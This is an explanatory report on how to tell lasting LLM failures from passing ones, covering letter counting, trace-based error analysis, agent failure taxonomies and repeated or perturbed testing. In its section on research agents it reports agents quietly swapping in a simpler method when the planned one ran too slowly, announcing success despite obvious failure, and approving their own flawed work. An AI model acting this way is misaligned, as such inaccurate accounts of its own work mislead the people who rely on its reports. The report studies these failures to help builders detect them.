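# Constructive scepticism about large language models: telling lasting failures from passing ones, and choosing research accordingly

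## What makes a failure systematic, persistent or transient

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, as do software agents that write code or search the scientific literature. The same model can do expert work and fail at something a child finds easy. People who build on LLMs or study them have to guess which of these failures will still be there in a year or two, and constructive scepticism is a way to make those guesses testable.

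Miscounting the letters of a word is the best-known case. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), Conde, Martínez and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how often the letter r occurs in each of 7,790 English words, and it gave the wrong number for 15.25% of them. The usual explanation is that an LLM never receives letters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters that are common in writing, and the model works on those. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026). A capital letter or a leading space produces different tokens for the same word. The model has to learn each token's spelling indirectly, from its training text.

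A builder who runs into this error needs to know whether it recurs in a way they can describe in advance, and whether it will last.

### Recurrence and duration

A failure is systematic if it recurs whenever a describable kind of input comes up, across repeated tries and rewordings. Letter-counting errors met this definition. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on questions about 175,000 strings and found that accuracy fell as words got longer (an average correlation of −0.21) and as the letter occurred more often (−0.31), but the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered (−0.05). *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) similarly found that models counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. We can therefore know what triggers a failure even when the popular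 explanation of its cause, in this case tokenization, is doubtful.

The failure at letter counting was also transient, meaning that it became too small to matter in practice as models of the same basic kind improved. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class letter counting as expired, meaning the effect has dropped to a fifth or less of its original size. This trend does not cover every model that somebody might deploy. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), older open models such as Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 still scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

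Results on a very similar task have been different. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as the letter a repeated between commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it returns the exact number more often than not. Accuracy stays near perfect up to that length, then collapses within a narrow range of lengths, and repeat tests find the collapse in roughly the same place. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can take in at once grew about 80-fold. The failure is systematic because it recurs at roughly the same length, and so far it is persistent because it has lasted through several generations of models while other abilities improved.

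Sporadic failures appear on some tries and not on others, with no trigger that anyone can name. To separate them from systematic ones, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that picks the same wrong option every time has high bias, and one whose answers vary between attempts has high variance. In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models made fewer errors on easy questions, and variance made up a smaller share of the remaining errors. Random errors on easy questions are therefore a fair example of a transient failure.

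Failures that are both sporadic and persistent, the remaining combination, are the hardest to identify with confidence. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance held steady or rose with model size, though the trend is noisy. But random error can shrink even as its share grows. If total error falls from 40 to 20 while the random share climbs from 50% to 60%, random error drops from 20 to 12. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute the trend, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite on the same raw data. They also argue that varying answers may reflect an ambiguous question, or a model with no preference between the options. On 175 short questions chosen to exclude both possibilities, OpenAI and Anthropic models gave compatible answers on all 20 tries for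 71% to 94% of the questions. Because those questions are clear by design, the result is limited evidence about hard problems.

Dai and Fan provide better candidates for this combination. In 284 of their 296 measurements, a model's first wrong count was an isolated slip, below the length at which it broke down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, still made a few such slips. Whether they are becoming rarer is an open question. Even rare slips matter in long tasks, because they make failure predictable from the task's length. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − γ)^N. With γ at 1%, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

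### Persistent against what?

Developers have four broad ways to improve what a model does, which this report calls levers. A failure that persists under one lever may disappear immediately under another, so a claim that a failure is persistent is incomplete unless it names the lever.

Pretraining scale is the oldest of them. In pretraining, a model predicts the hidden continuation of text fragments and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) according to how wrong it was. The average prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. For parameter count N, the error is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α is a measured constant. Sato's zero-error horizon, from *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), can show how scale affects a single skill. It is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication,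 with size defined as the larger of the two numbers, the horizon was 0 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 42 for the largest, which has 144 times as many parameters.

In post-training, developers teach a pretrained model by showing it worked examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few thousand words, each labelled with its number of r's. The model's error rate in counting r's fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. Its error rate for m, which it had not practised, also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, but the rate for a barely changed, from 12.98% to 12.62%. The improvement therefore carried over to other letters, but not reliably.

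Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer. Reasoning models use more of it by writing out intermediate steps before they reply. This can help with one kind of counting and not another. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count up to 20 target items scattered through a long passage. Without reasoning, in short passages, median accuracy was 100% for three targets and 0% for twenty. Switching reasoning on raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. But when Dai and Fan tested 77 models on counting identical items, the median gain from reasoning was zero, even though it used 224 times as many output tokens. They argue that written steps help only when the text offers something to tie them to, so a model can list scattered targets one by one but has no way to mark where it stopped among identical items.

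The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, checks and control flow. Without tools, and told to reply with only an integer, GPT-5.2 got every product right up to 126 × 126 and then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Sato notes that a calculator could remove this limit, provided that the model calls it. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a long run of identical items into a tool call, the models began to make copying errors after a few hundred items. A counting program may therefore give the wrong answer if it relies on the model to pass it the string, even though it would count the original correctly.

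Changing the architecture is more drastic than any of these. When Rabe and colleagues added spelling information to a small model's token representations, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but its accuracy at spelling words backwards stayed at zero. The term "fundamental limit" is best kept for a failure that follows from a stated property of the architecture, the training objective or the task, so that scaling up the same approach cannot remove it.

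### The word "fundamental" in the research literature

Researchers often use the word more loosely. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) sort failures into three types in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture and affect many kinds of task. Examples include counting, basic arithmetic and the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". Application-specific limitations belong to a domain where people expect competence, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness issues are cases where a model seems to perform adequately until someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question or renames the variables in a program. The types can overlap. For instance, Song and colleagues treat cognitive biases as fundamental failures that surface as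 robustness issues.

The label "fundamental" is a useful guide to how far a failure spreads, but a weaker guide to how long it will last, because the label often rests on the behaviour of models that developers have since replaced. For counting, the survey's evidence includes the GPT-4o experiment, and the causes it lists include the composition of the training data, which developers can change without changing the architecture. The case for calling the reversal curse fundamental is better, because researchers trace it to a specific property of the models, which is that they are trained only to predict forwards. The survey reports that BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, does not show it. Even so, Queen and Zou find the reversal curse weakened in current models. Song and colleagues recognise the problem of outdated evidence, and call for benchmarks that keep historically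 hard cases and regularly test the latest models on them.

An older essay, *What can LLMs never do?*, made a simpler distinction between failures due to missing training data and failures due to how LLMs work. It warned that nearly every failure looks like it is due to how LLMs work, but quite often the cause is missing training data. That still seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust a first impression.

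### Constructive scepticism, and the dispute around it

Constructive scepticism means doubting a specific ability of LLMs in a way that can be tested, and using the result to decide what to build or research. Concluding from a miscounted word that LLMs cannot reason is dismissive, because the claim is too broad for any later result to refute. The assumption that scale will fix everything cannot be refuted either, since anyone who holds it can always say the next model will succeed. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin announced that GPTs would never solve a puzzle called the A::B problem, and offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong. Someone collected the money within a day. Although his "never" was dismissive, the bounty was constructive because it specified a task and a result that would settle the question.

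A developer's application might need to report how many identical entries a machine log contains. The measurements by Dai and Fan are a reason to count the entries with ordinary code, but not a reason to doubt the model's summary of the log.

Sceptics expect lasting limits because LLMs so often seem to succeed only on problems close to their training examples. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes how Nouha Dziri's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. The model did very well on similar problems but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination it was not trained on. Binghui Peng and colleagues later proved that any given transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, cannot solve some tasks built from many dependent parts. A larger model can handle larger problems, but some problems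 will always be too large for it. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, accepts the more recent headline results in mathematics but argues that mathematics is the best possible case, because a theorem comes with an exact specification and a mechanical check. Elsewhere, he argues, small changes to a familiar task still lead to outright failure or to gaming of the success measure.

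Scaling optimists can point to what has happened to the sceptics' examples. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time in early 2023, and Queen and Zou class 44% of their 50 findings as expired. Optimists also have evidence that larger models do more than memorise. In Sato's tests of Qwen2.5, the correlation between accuracy on a multiplication and frequency statistics from a large body of web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, as one would expect if the larger model had learnt something closer to a procedure. As for the proofs, Haotian Ye and colleagues showed that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems in a harder class than it can solve in one pass, though Ye cautions that real models may not reach that theoretical limit.

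The two camps disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Kruer himself grants that the leading laboratories can teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success. The camps still disagree about how well models do in the gaps between the tasks they were taught, and whether those gaps are closing. The answer probably differs from one ability to another, so it is more useful to ask about each separately.

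A builder first makes an application, uses it, and reads the records of what went wrong. The builder then has to confirm that the fault lies with the model and not with the prompt or the tools, check whether newer models make the same mistake, and find out whether extra training has removed the failure or only the tested examples of it. Next, the builder considers theoretical arguments that the failure is permanent and how earlier claims of permanence turned out. These steps should come before deciding whether to build around the failure or wait, and which research, including safety research, better models will not make redundant.

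## Finding failures by building and using an application

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it can reveal only the failures its designers thought of. That works for counting letters, but it is harder to anticipate what tenants will type into a letting agency's chatbot, or what an agent (an LLM that acts through tools, for instance by running code) will do at step 40 of a job that began to go wrong at step 12. People who build an application and rely on it run into such failures without having to think of them first.

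Part of the difference is in the inputs. The podcast How I AI describes a message to a rental assistant that began "Hello there. What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this for a question about special offers instead of asking what it meant, and the misunderstanding affected everything that followed. The publisher O'Reilly describes a start-up, a composite of several real projects, that was building document search for students. People often ask such tools "What docs do you have access to?", but few engineers plan for this question. The software fetches passages that resemble the question, and a question about the whole collection may not resemble any of them. The software tester James Bach (2025) makes the general point in *Seriously Testing LLMs* that whatever someone prompts a model to do, nobody has had the chance to test it in exactly that form.

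Someone who depends on the output also has a reason to check it. A tenant who is given the wrong viewing time loses an afternoon, while the same error on a test lowers the model's score by one point. The tenant knows which flat they wanted to see, so they can tell if the model has chosen the wrong one.

### Relying on one's own agents

In 2023 the AI company Imbue made this a research method. It announced that it was building agents, mostly for writing code, to use in-house "within serious contexts of use". Its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, described the results in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*. An agent that changed the colour of a button on a website worked moderately well, but another that wrote tests for code constantly went wrong. Most of the agents did not work well, and Qiu said that one which succeeds half the time is annoying to use. Daily use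 taught the staff how reliable an agent has to be before people want it, which they could not have learned from an accuracy score. They also reached a limit on performance that extra prompting and self-criticism did not remove. Qiu attributed it to weak reasoning in the models and poor tools for building on them.

Two years later, coding agents could write and run whole experiments, and the complaints had changed. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have LLMs turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revision and outlines. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth, on detecting prompts that get round a model's safety training, produced one of the 48 papers accepted from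 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author.

A final score would have hidden what went wrong in one of the failures. The plan was to train a planner, which searches through possible futures, together with a model of an uncertain environment. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code responded by replacing the search with a simpler standard method, which ran. The experiment could not have tested the idea anyway, because the game was so easy that both the new method and the one it was meant to beat avoided every disaster. An evaluating agent caught both problems, but only after the work was done.

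Trehan and Chopra call the substitution "implementation drift", one of six failure modes they saw recur. The agents also fell back on what was common in their training data. In one project they kept reinstalling an abandoned software library despite repeated instructions to use another. They lost track of earlier decisions in long sessions, for example by making up new settings instead of reading the ones in the plan. They announced success despite obvious failure, and described their work as the "first ever paper" in a field. They lacked a specialist's working knowledge, and once went ahead with a comparison although their baseline performed 95% below its published level. They also showed poor judgement about experimental design, for example by planning to train on a fixed dataset with an algorithm that has to gather its own data.

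Trehan and Chopra studied only four attempts, identified the failures by eye, ran no controlled comparisons and reported no frequencies. Their claim about premature success has the best support, because other teams saw the same problem. Trehan and Chopra cite researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, who complained of "p-hacking and eureka-ing" by their agents, and scientists working with GPT-5, who saw models "confidently declare victory when numerical signals are still obviously noise". But the model may not be the only cause. Trehan and Chopra traced some of the false successes to an evaluating agent that read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, and a builder can change that without changing the model.

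The memory failures are the most likely to be out of date. Trehan and Chopra attributed them to the short span over which models stayed reliable. They cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that the best system of November 2025 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR estimated that task length at up to 27 hours, using a newer set of tasks.

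### Error analysis, step by step

Incidents like these show that a failure happens, but not how often. Error analysis is a way to count them. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI applications, adapted it from qualitative social research. They set out the steps in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025).

The builder begins by collecting traces. A trace is the full record of one run of an application, with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. If the application has no users yet, the builder can start with invented messages. Someone who knows the subject reads each trace and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong, since later errors are often consequences of it. They then group similar notes, name each group and count the notes in it. They keep reading until new traces stop revealing new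 kinds of failure or changing the existing ones. Social researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

An LLM can help, but not at the beginning. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends reviewing about 100 traces and having a person read at least the first 30 without an LLM, because its early suggestions can bias the reader's judgement. The LLM can then search the remaining traces for likely instances of what the reader has described, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. If an LLM groups the reader's notes, people also need to check the groups. In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (2025), Bakshi recalls a lesson in which ChatGPT sorted the notes into categories and left out "Did not invoke tool".

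Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the marking criteria first and then apply them. Readers discover what they count as a failure partly by reading cases they had not foreseen, so the criteria have to change as they read.

In an invented example, a letting agency has an assistant that answers questions and books viewings, and an employee reads 100 randomly chosen conversations. She finds nothing wrong in 62. The other 38 fall into the following categories.

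| First thing that went wrong | Traces | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed at an unclear message instead of asking | 13 | Model, or a prompt that never mentions asking |
| Said a flat was free without looking it up | 9 | Model, or a vague description of the tool |
| Misread the calendar's reply | 6 | Model, or a confusing date format |
| Could not answer about pets | 5 | Prompt, which omits the policy |
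| Ignored a request for a human | 3 | Model or prompt |
| Calendar did not respond | 2 | Software |

Sixteen of the 38 conversations ended with a viewing booked for the wrong time or place, but the booking step worked correctly in all of them. The trouble began with a misunderstood message in eight, an invented vacancy in five and a misread calendar in three. If she had counted how conversations ended instead of where they first went wrong, wrong bookings would have been the most common failure, and she would have worked on the booking step.

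Her criteria changed as she reviewed the traces. At first she passed any guess that turned out to be right. In trace 35, a wrong guess sent a tenant to the wrong building, and she decided that guessing about an address is a failure even when the guess is right. She went back over the first 34 traces and marked two more as failures.

The counts are too rough to show reliably which of the top two groups is more common. With 13 cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and with 9 cases, from 5% to 16%. A reader can also reach saturation and still miss a rare failure that matters a great deal. If a kind of failure occurs in 3% of conversations, there is about a 5% chance that 100 random traces contain no example of it, and if it occurs in 1%, the chance is 37%.

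Husain and Shankar now advise starting from a deliberately varied sample and letting an LLM look for more failures like those the reader has found. This uncovers kinds of failure faster, but the counts no longer estimate how common each kind is. A builder who wants those rates needs a separate random sample.

The table's groups are candidates for systematic failures, because each corresponds to a kind of input or situation that may trigger the failure. At least seven of the 38 cases, those involving the missing pet policy and the broken calendar, are not evidence about LLMs. The others need repeat runs and better prompts before anyone can attribute them to the model.

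### The step from which a run never recovers

Noting the first failure is a shortcut that can mislead on long runs, because agents often recover from early mistakes. In *AgentRx*, a project led from Microsoft, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look instead for the critical failure, which they define as the first one from which the agent does not recover. Their annotators first marked every point in a run at which the agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, with a short note and a reason. They then traced the chain of causes to identify the critical failure, which alone determined the category for the whole run.

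The distinction matters most where errors are plentiful. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, the annotators marked 295 failures, nearly seven per run. One of these runs became unrecoverable when the coordinating agent made up a file path. An earlier dataset had labelled a previous step as the cause, but the coordinator had recovered from that step by handing the job from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. A builder who trusted the earlier label would have tried to fix the web browsing.

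Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs this way. To check that the categories meant the same to different people, three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each run took 20 to 24 minutes to read, and the whole set took 62.5 hours.

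Barke and colleagues therefore built a tool, also called AgentRx, to do part of the reading. It generates checks from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the run so far. Each check has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. For example, when an agent acting as a shop assistant looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, the tool counted the options again in the data the agent had received. An LLM then reads the list of violations along with the run and identifies the critical step and its cause.

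On retail customer-service runs, the tool found the exact critical step 42.7% of the time, against 29.9% for the same LLM without the checks. On Magentic-One, the figures were 36.4% and 32.6%. Both methods exceeded 80% on Flash, a system for diagnosing cloud incidents, but the typical Flash run has only three steps. The tool can suggest where to look in a long trace, but it can't yet replace a person reading the trace, and its mistakes are often of the kind it was built to prevent. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. The tool instead identified the critical failure as a safety filter that stopped the run at step 51, long after the coordinator's error.

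### Comparing failures across systems

A team that invents its own labels cannot compare its results with anyone else's. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues proposed a common list for multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorts 14 failure modes, derived from traces, into three categories. System design problems include repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification and acting against one's own stated reasoning. Task verification problems include stopping too early and approving a wrong result. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88, so trained readers can apply the definitions consistently. Cemri and colleagues also built an LLM judge to apply the labels at scale, but agreement among people on 15 traces does not guarantee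 that the judge is accurate.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces from IT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out IT operations work. In each trace, the same kind of agent investigated outages using one of three models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how often incorrect verification appeared in failed and successful runs for the same three models. The table combines results from both sources. Recall measures how much of the correct diagnosis the agent's answer included.

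| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that a stronger model tends to fail in one isolated place, whereas errors in weaker models cause further errors. The counts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a run with five kinds of failure may contain one cause and four consequences, or five separate faults, and the two can be distinguished only by the order of events. Their closer reading gives the conclusion some support. GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24% of its traces and then forgot which alerts it was investigating. Kimi-K2 abandoned the incident in about a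 quarter of its failed runs, often to debug its own scripts after a minor tool error.

Successful runs are as important to read as failed ones. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. Repetition is often sensible in this kind of work, since an engineer will recheck a metric to see whether a repair has held. Looking only at failed traces would have made repetition seem like a leading cause of failure.

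The same comparison helps explain a contradiction in the study. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later list it among the failures from which agents recover. For Gemini-3-Flash, it was 4.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, which makes it a useful warning sign. For the other two models the ratio was only about 1.9, and half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained it. Some of the association also comes from how incorrect verification is defined, because a run that ends in a wrong answer usually includes a check that accepted that answer.

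Even so, agents approved their own bad work both here and in the attempts at research papers, with different models and very different tasks. That makes this failure a better candidate for a lasting one than any seen in a single application. It is still only a candidate, because comparing models of different strengths at one time cannot show whether a failure persists from one generation to the next.

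A shared list can also hide failures it does not name. When Barke and colleagues ran their tool on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a cause with no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep private information. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not occur in this setting because they require a shared process. The setting also has failures of its own. It seems wiser to write free notes first and match them to a published list afterwards.

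### How the analysis goes wrong

Builders who read only the conversations that drew a complaint will miss most of the failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had LLMs label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the LLMs marked a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failing conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users accepted a confident false answer, and many just left. Among failing conversations in which the user wrote more than once, and so had a chance to object, the share with no sign of a problem was 50%.

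Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress on these requests. The finding that most remaining failures are invisible has weaker support, because the experiment had no users who could have reacted to the new answers.

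Builders also tend to be more skilled with models than other users are. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the model. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Of those failures, 22.1% were invisible among the most skilled users and 85.6% among the least skilled. Multiplying these figures gives an invisible failure in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users'. The contrast is partly circular, since pushing back on a bad answer counts as skill and also makes the failure visible. But it suggests that builders who test their own product will see many failures on hard tasks and overlook the ones that novices accept without comment.

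Logs of real use can be lopsided too. About 16% of Potts and Sudhof's original sample came from a single image-generation prompt that went viral in 2023, and another 6% apparently came from someone running a chatbot for a gaming group. They removed both before the main analysis. Someone reading a sample of 100 traces could easily mistake a cluster like that for the application's main problem.

Sometimes the specification is at fault. The start-up in O'Reilly's story first defined success as the student finding the interaction helpful, which gives a reader almost no basis for grading a response. In the retail runs that Barke and colleagues studied, the most common critical failure, at 33.3%, was that the agent lacked information it needed from the user. MAST has a label for failing to ask for clarification, so when a user never said which order to cancel, the failure could be attributed either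 to the user or to the model for not asking. That judgement depends on what the application's instructions require. If they don't cover the case, the people who wrote them are responsible for the failure, at least until somebody tests instructions that do.

Automated judges are particularly bad at noticing this. With or without its checks, the AgentRx tool correctly labelled none of the retail failures that the annotators had attributed to missing information. An LLM that reads a trace may share the assumptions of the LLM that produced it. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes classroom demonstrations in which ChatGPT reads a trace containing errors and judges that the assistant was correct.

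Using several LLM judges is not enough to establish what failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges with identical inputs and definitions can disagree. When they do agree, it may be because they saw the same evidence. Potts and Sudhof's two LLM annotators agreed on 94% of cases when both read the same short report of warning signs, and on 86% when each read the conversation itself.

A judge should be trusted only if its labels match a person's. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each kind of failure, with 40% to 45% of them held back for a single final test. Many failures can be checked with ordinary code instead of a judge. For example, code can check whether the letting agency's assistant consulted the calendar before it said a flat was available. Similarly, Sebin and colleagues would let an agent declare that an outage is over only if the monitoring system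 shows that the alert has cleared.

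## Confirming that a failure belongs to the model

The letting agency's employee has 13 conversations in which the assistant guessed at the meaning of an unclear message. She suspects the model, but a bad answer can also come from bad luck, a vague prompt, a broken tool or a mistake in her marking, and each needs a different fix. She can narrow down the cause by sending the same messages again, then sending altered versions, then giving the model all the help she can think of.

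### Repeating the question

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 90% of the 1,000 answers right. If its errors are sporadic and every question carries the same 10% risk, the chance that it gets a given question wrong all ten times is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. It gets about 35 questions right every time and most of the others wrong once or twice. If the errors are systematic, it gets about ten questions wrong every time and the other 90 right every time. The average is 90% in both cases, so the builder has to count failures for each question to tell them apart.

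The right repair depends on whether the errors are sporadic or systematic. Majority voting, which means asking several times and taking the most common answer, works well on sporadic errors. In the example, only about one question in 600 gets wrong answers on half or more of its ten tries. With systematic errors, voting leaves the same ten questions wrong. It can even do harm. If a model gives the right answer four times in ten and one particular wrong answer six times, voting over many tries will almost always select the wrong answer.

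Real models fall between these extremes, so it helps to have a rule for sorting their answers. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) counts a model as sure of a multiple-choice answer if it picks the same option at least nine times out of ten, and reports how often the sure answers are right. Wrong answers that meet this threshold are candidates for systematic failures, and the others need more runs.

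A stable total score does not show whether the same questions fail each time. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs of each model and prompt gave totals that differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, but a model could still be consistently wrong on some questions, such as those with restrictive wording. A stable total can also hide sporadic errors. If a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions, its total varies by only about one percentage point from run to run, even though mostly different questions fail each time.

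If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and errors are independent and equally likely on every input, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. The same rule explains why long tasks fail so often. When errors cluster on certain inputs, unbroken runs of success are more common than p^k predicts, and the size of the gap roughly measures the clustering.

A builder who sees no failures still needs to work out how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is γ, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − γ)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for γ gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ten clean runs of a new prompt are weak evidence that it works, because the bound is then about 26% (the 3/n approximation, which is loose for small n, gives 30%). The bound also applies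 only to the inputs tried, so 300 runs of one tenant's message are little evidence about another's.

When a model fails a question on all ten attempts, the answer key may be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has had this problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, and the exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), lists this estimate among its references. A model that answered such a question correctly every time would be marked wrong every time, just as if it had a systematic failure. A person checking the answer key should therefore start with the questions the model always fails.

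### Varying the question

Repeating a question can show that a model fails on it, but not which feature of the question causes the failure. A perturbation test changes a task in a way that should not matter and measures how much the success rate changes. For example, researchers reword questions, rename the people in them, or replace the familiar actions in a planning problem with invented words.

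These tests also help detect contamination, which is when a test's questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. One way to avoid this is to use questions newer than the model's training data. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes giving two models a school mathematics exam published in May 2024, seven months after their training data ended. But a new exam may be harder or easier than the old one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, whereas people did better. This suggests contamination, since a change in difficulty alone should have affected both groups the same way. Testing a model on an altered version of the same question allows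 a more direct comparison.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers released in 2024, made this approach well known. They turned questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated versions with different names and numbers. Every model they tested became less accurate when the numbers changed. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added an irrelevant remark. In a problem about picking kiwis, for instance, models subtracted five because the text mentioned that five were smaller than average.

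The result with the irrelevant remark is better evidence that the models were following the usual pattern of a word problem instead of working out what the question asked, because the remark doesn't change the arithmetic. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and then some drop in performance is to be expected. Both results are for models from 2024.

Perturbation tests need a baseline because some models give more than one answer even when the wording stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that for 15% to 30% of benchmark questions, a model gave more than one answer across different wordings. To attribute the variation to the wording, a builder has to run the original question just as many times and compare how much the answers vary in each set.

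*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparable test, combines variation with repetition. It collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the models worked without a system prompt, web search or code, so a faulty scaffold cannot explain the errors.

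The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try and passed 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of the questions right on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

If Astra's errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed only 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It passed far more, so its errors must cluster in a small number of them. All five leading models still solved every family at least once by the exam's measure of peak ability. Some inputs therefore seem to make an error much more likely but not certain, and a builder can often work around such errors, for instance by voting or by sending those inputs elsewhere.

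Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the exam's 544 questions, but even allowing for that, questions with pictures produced about twice as many wrong answers per question as those without.

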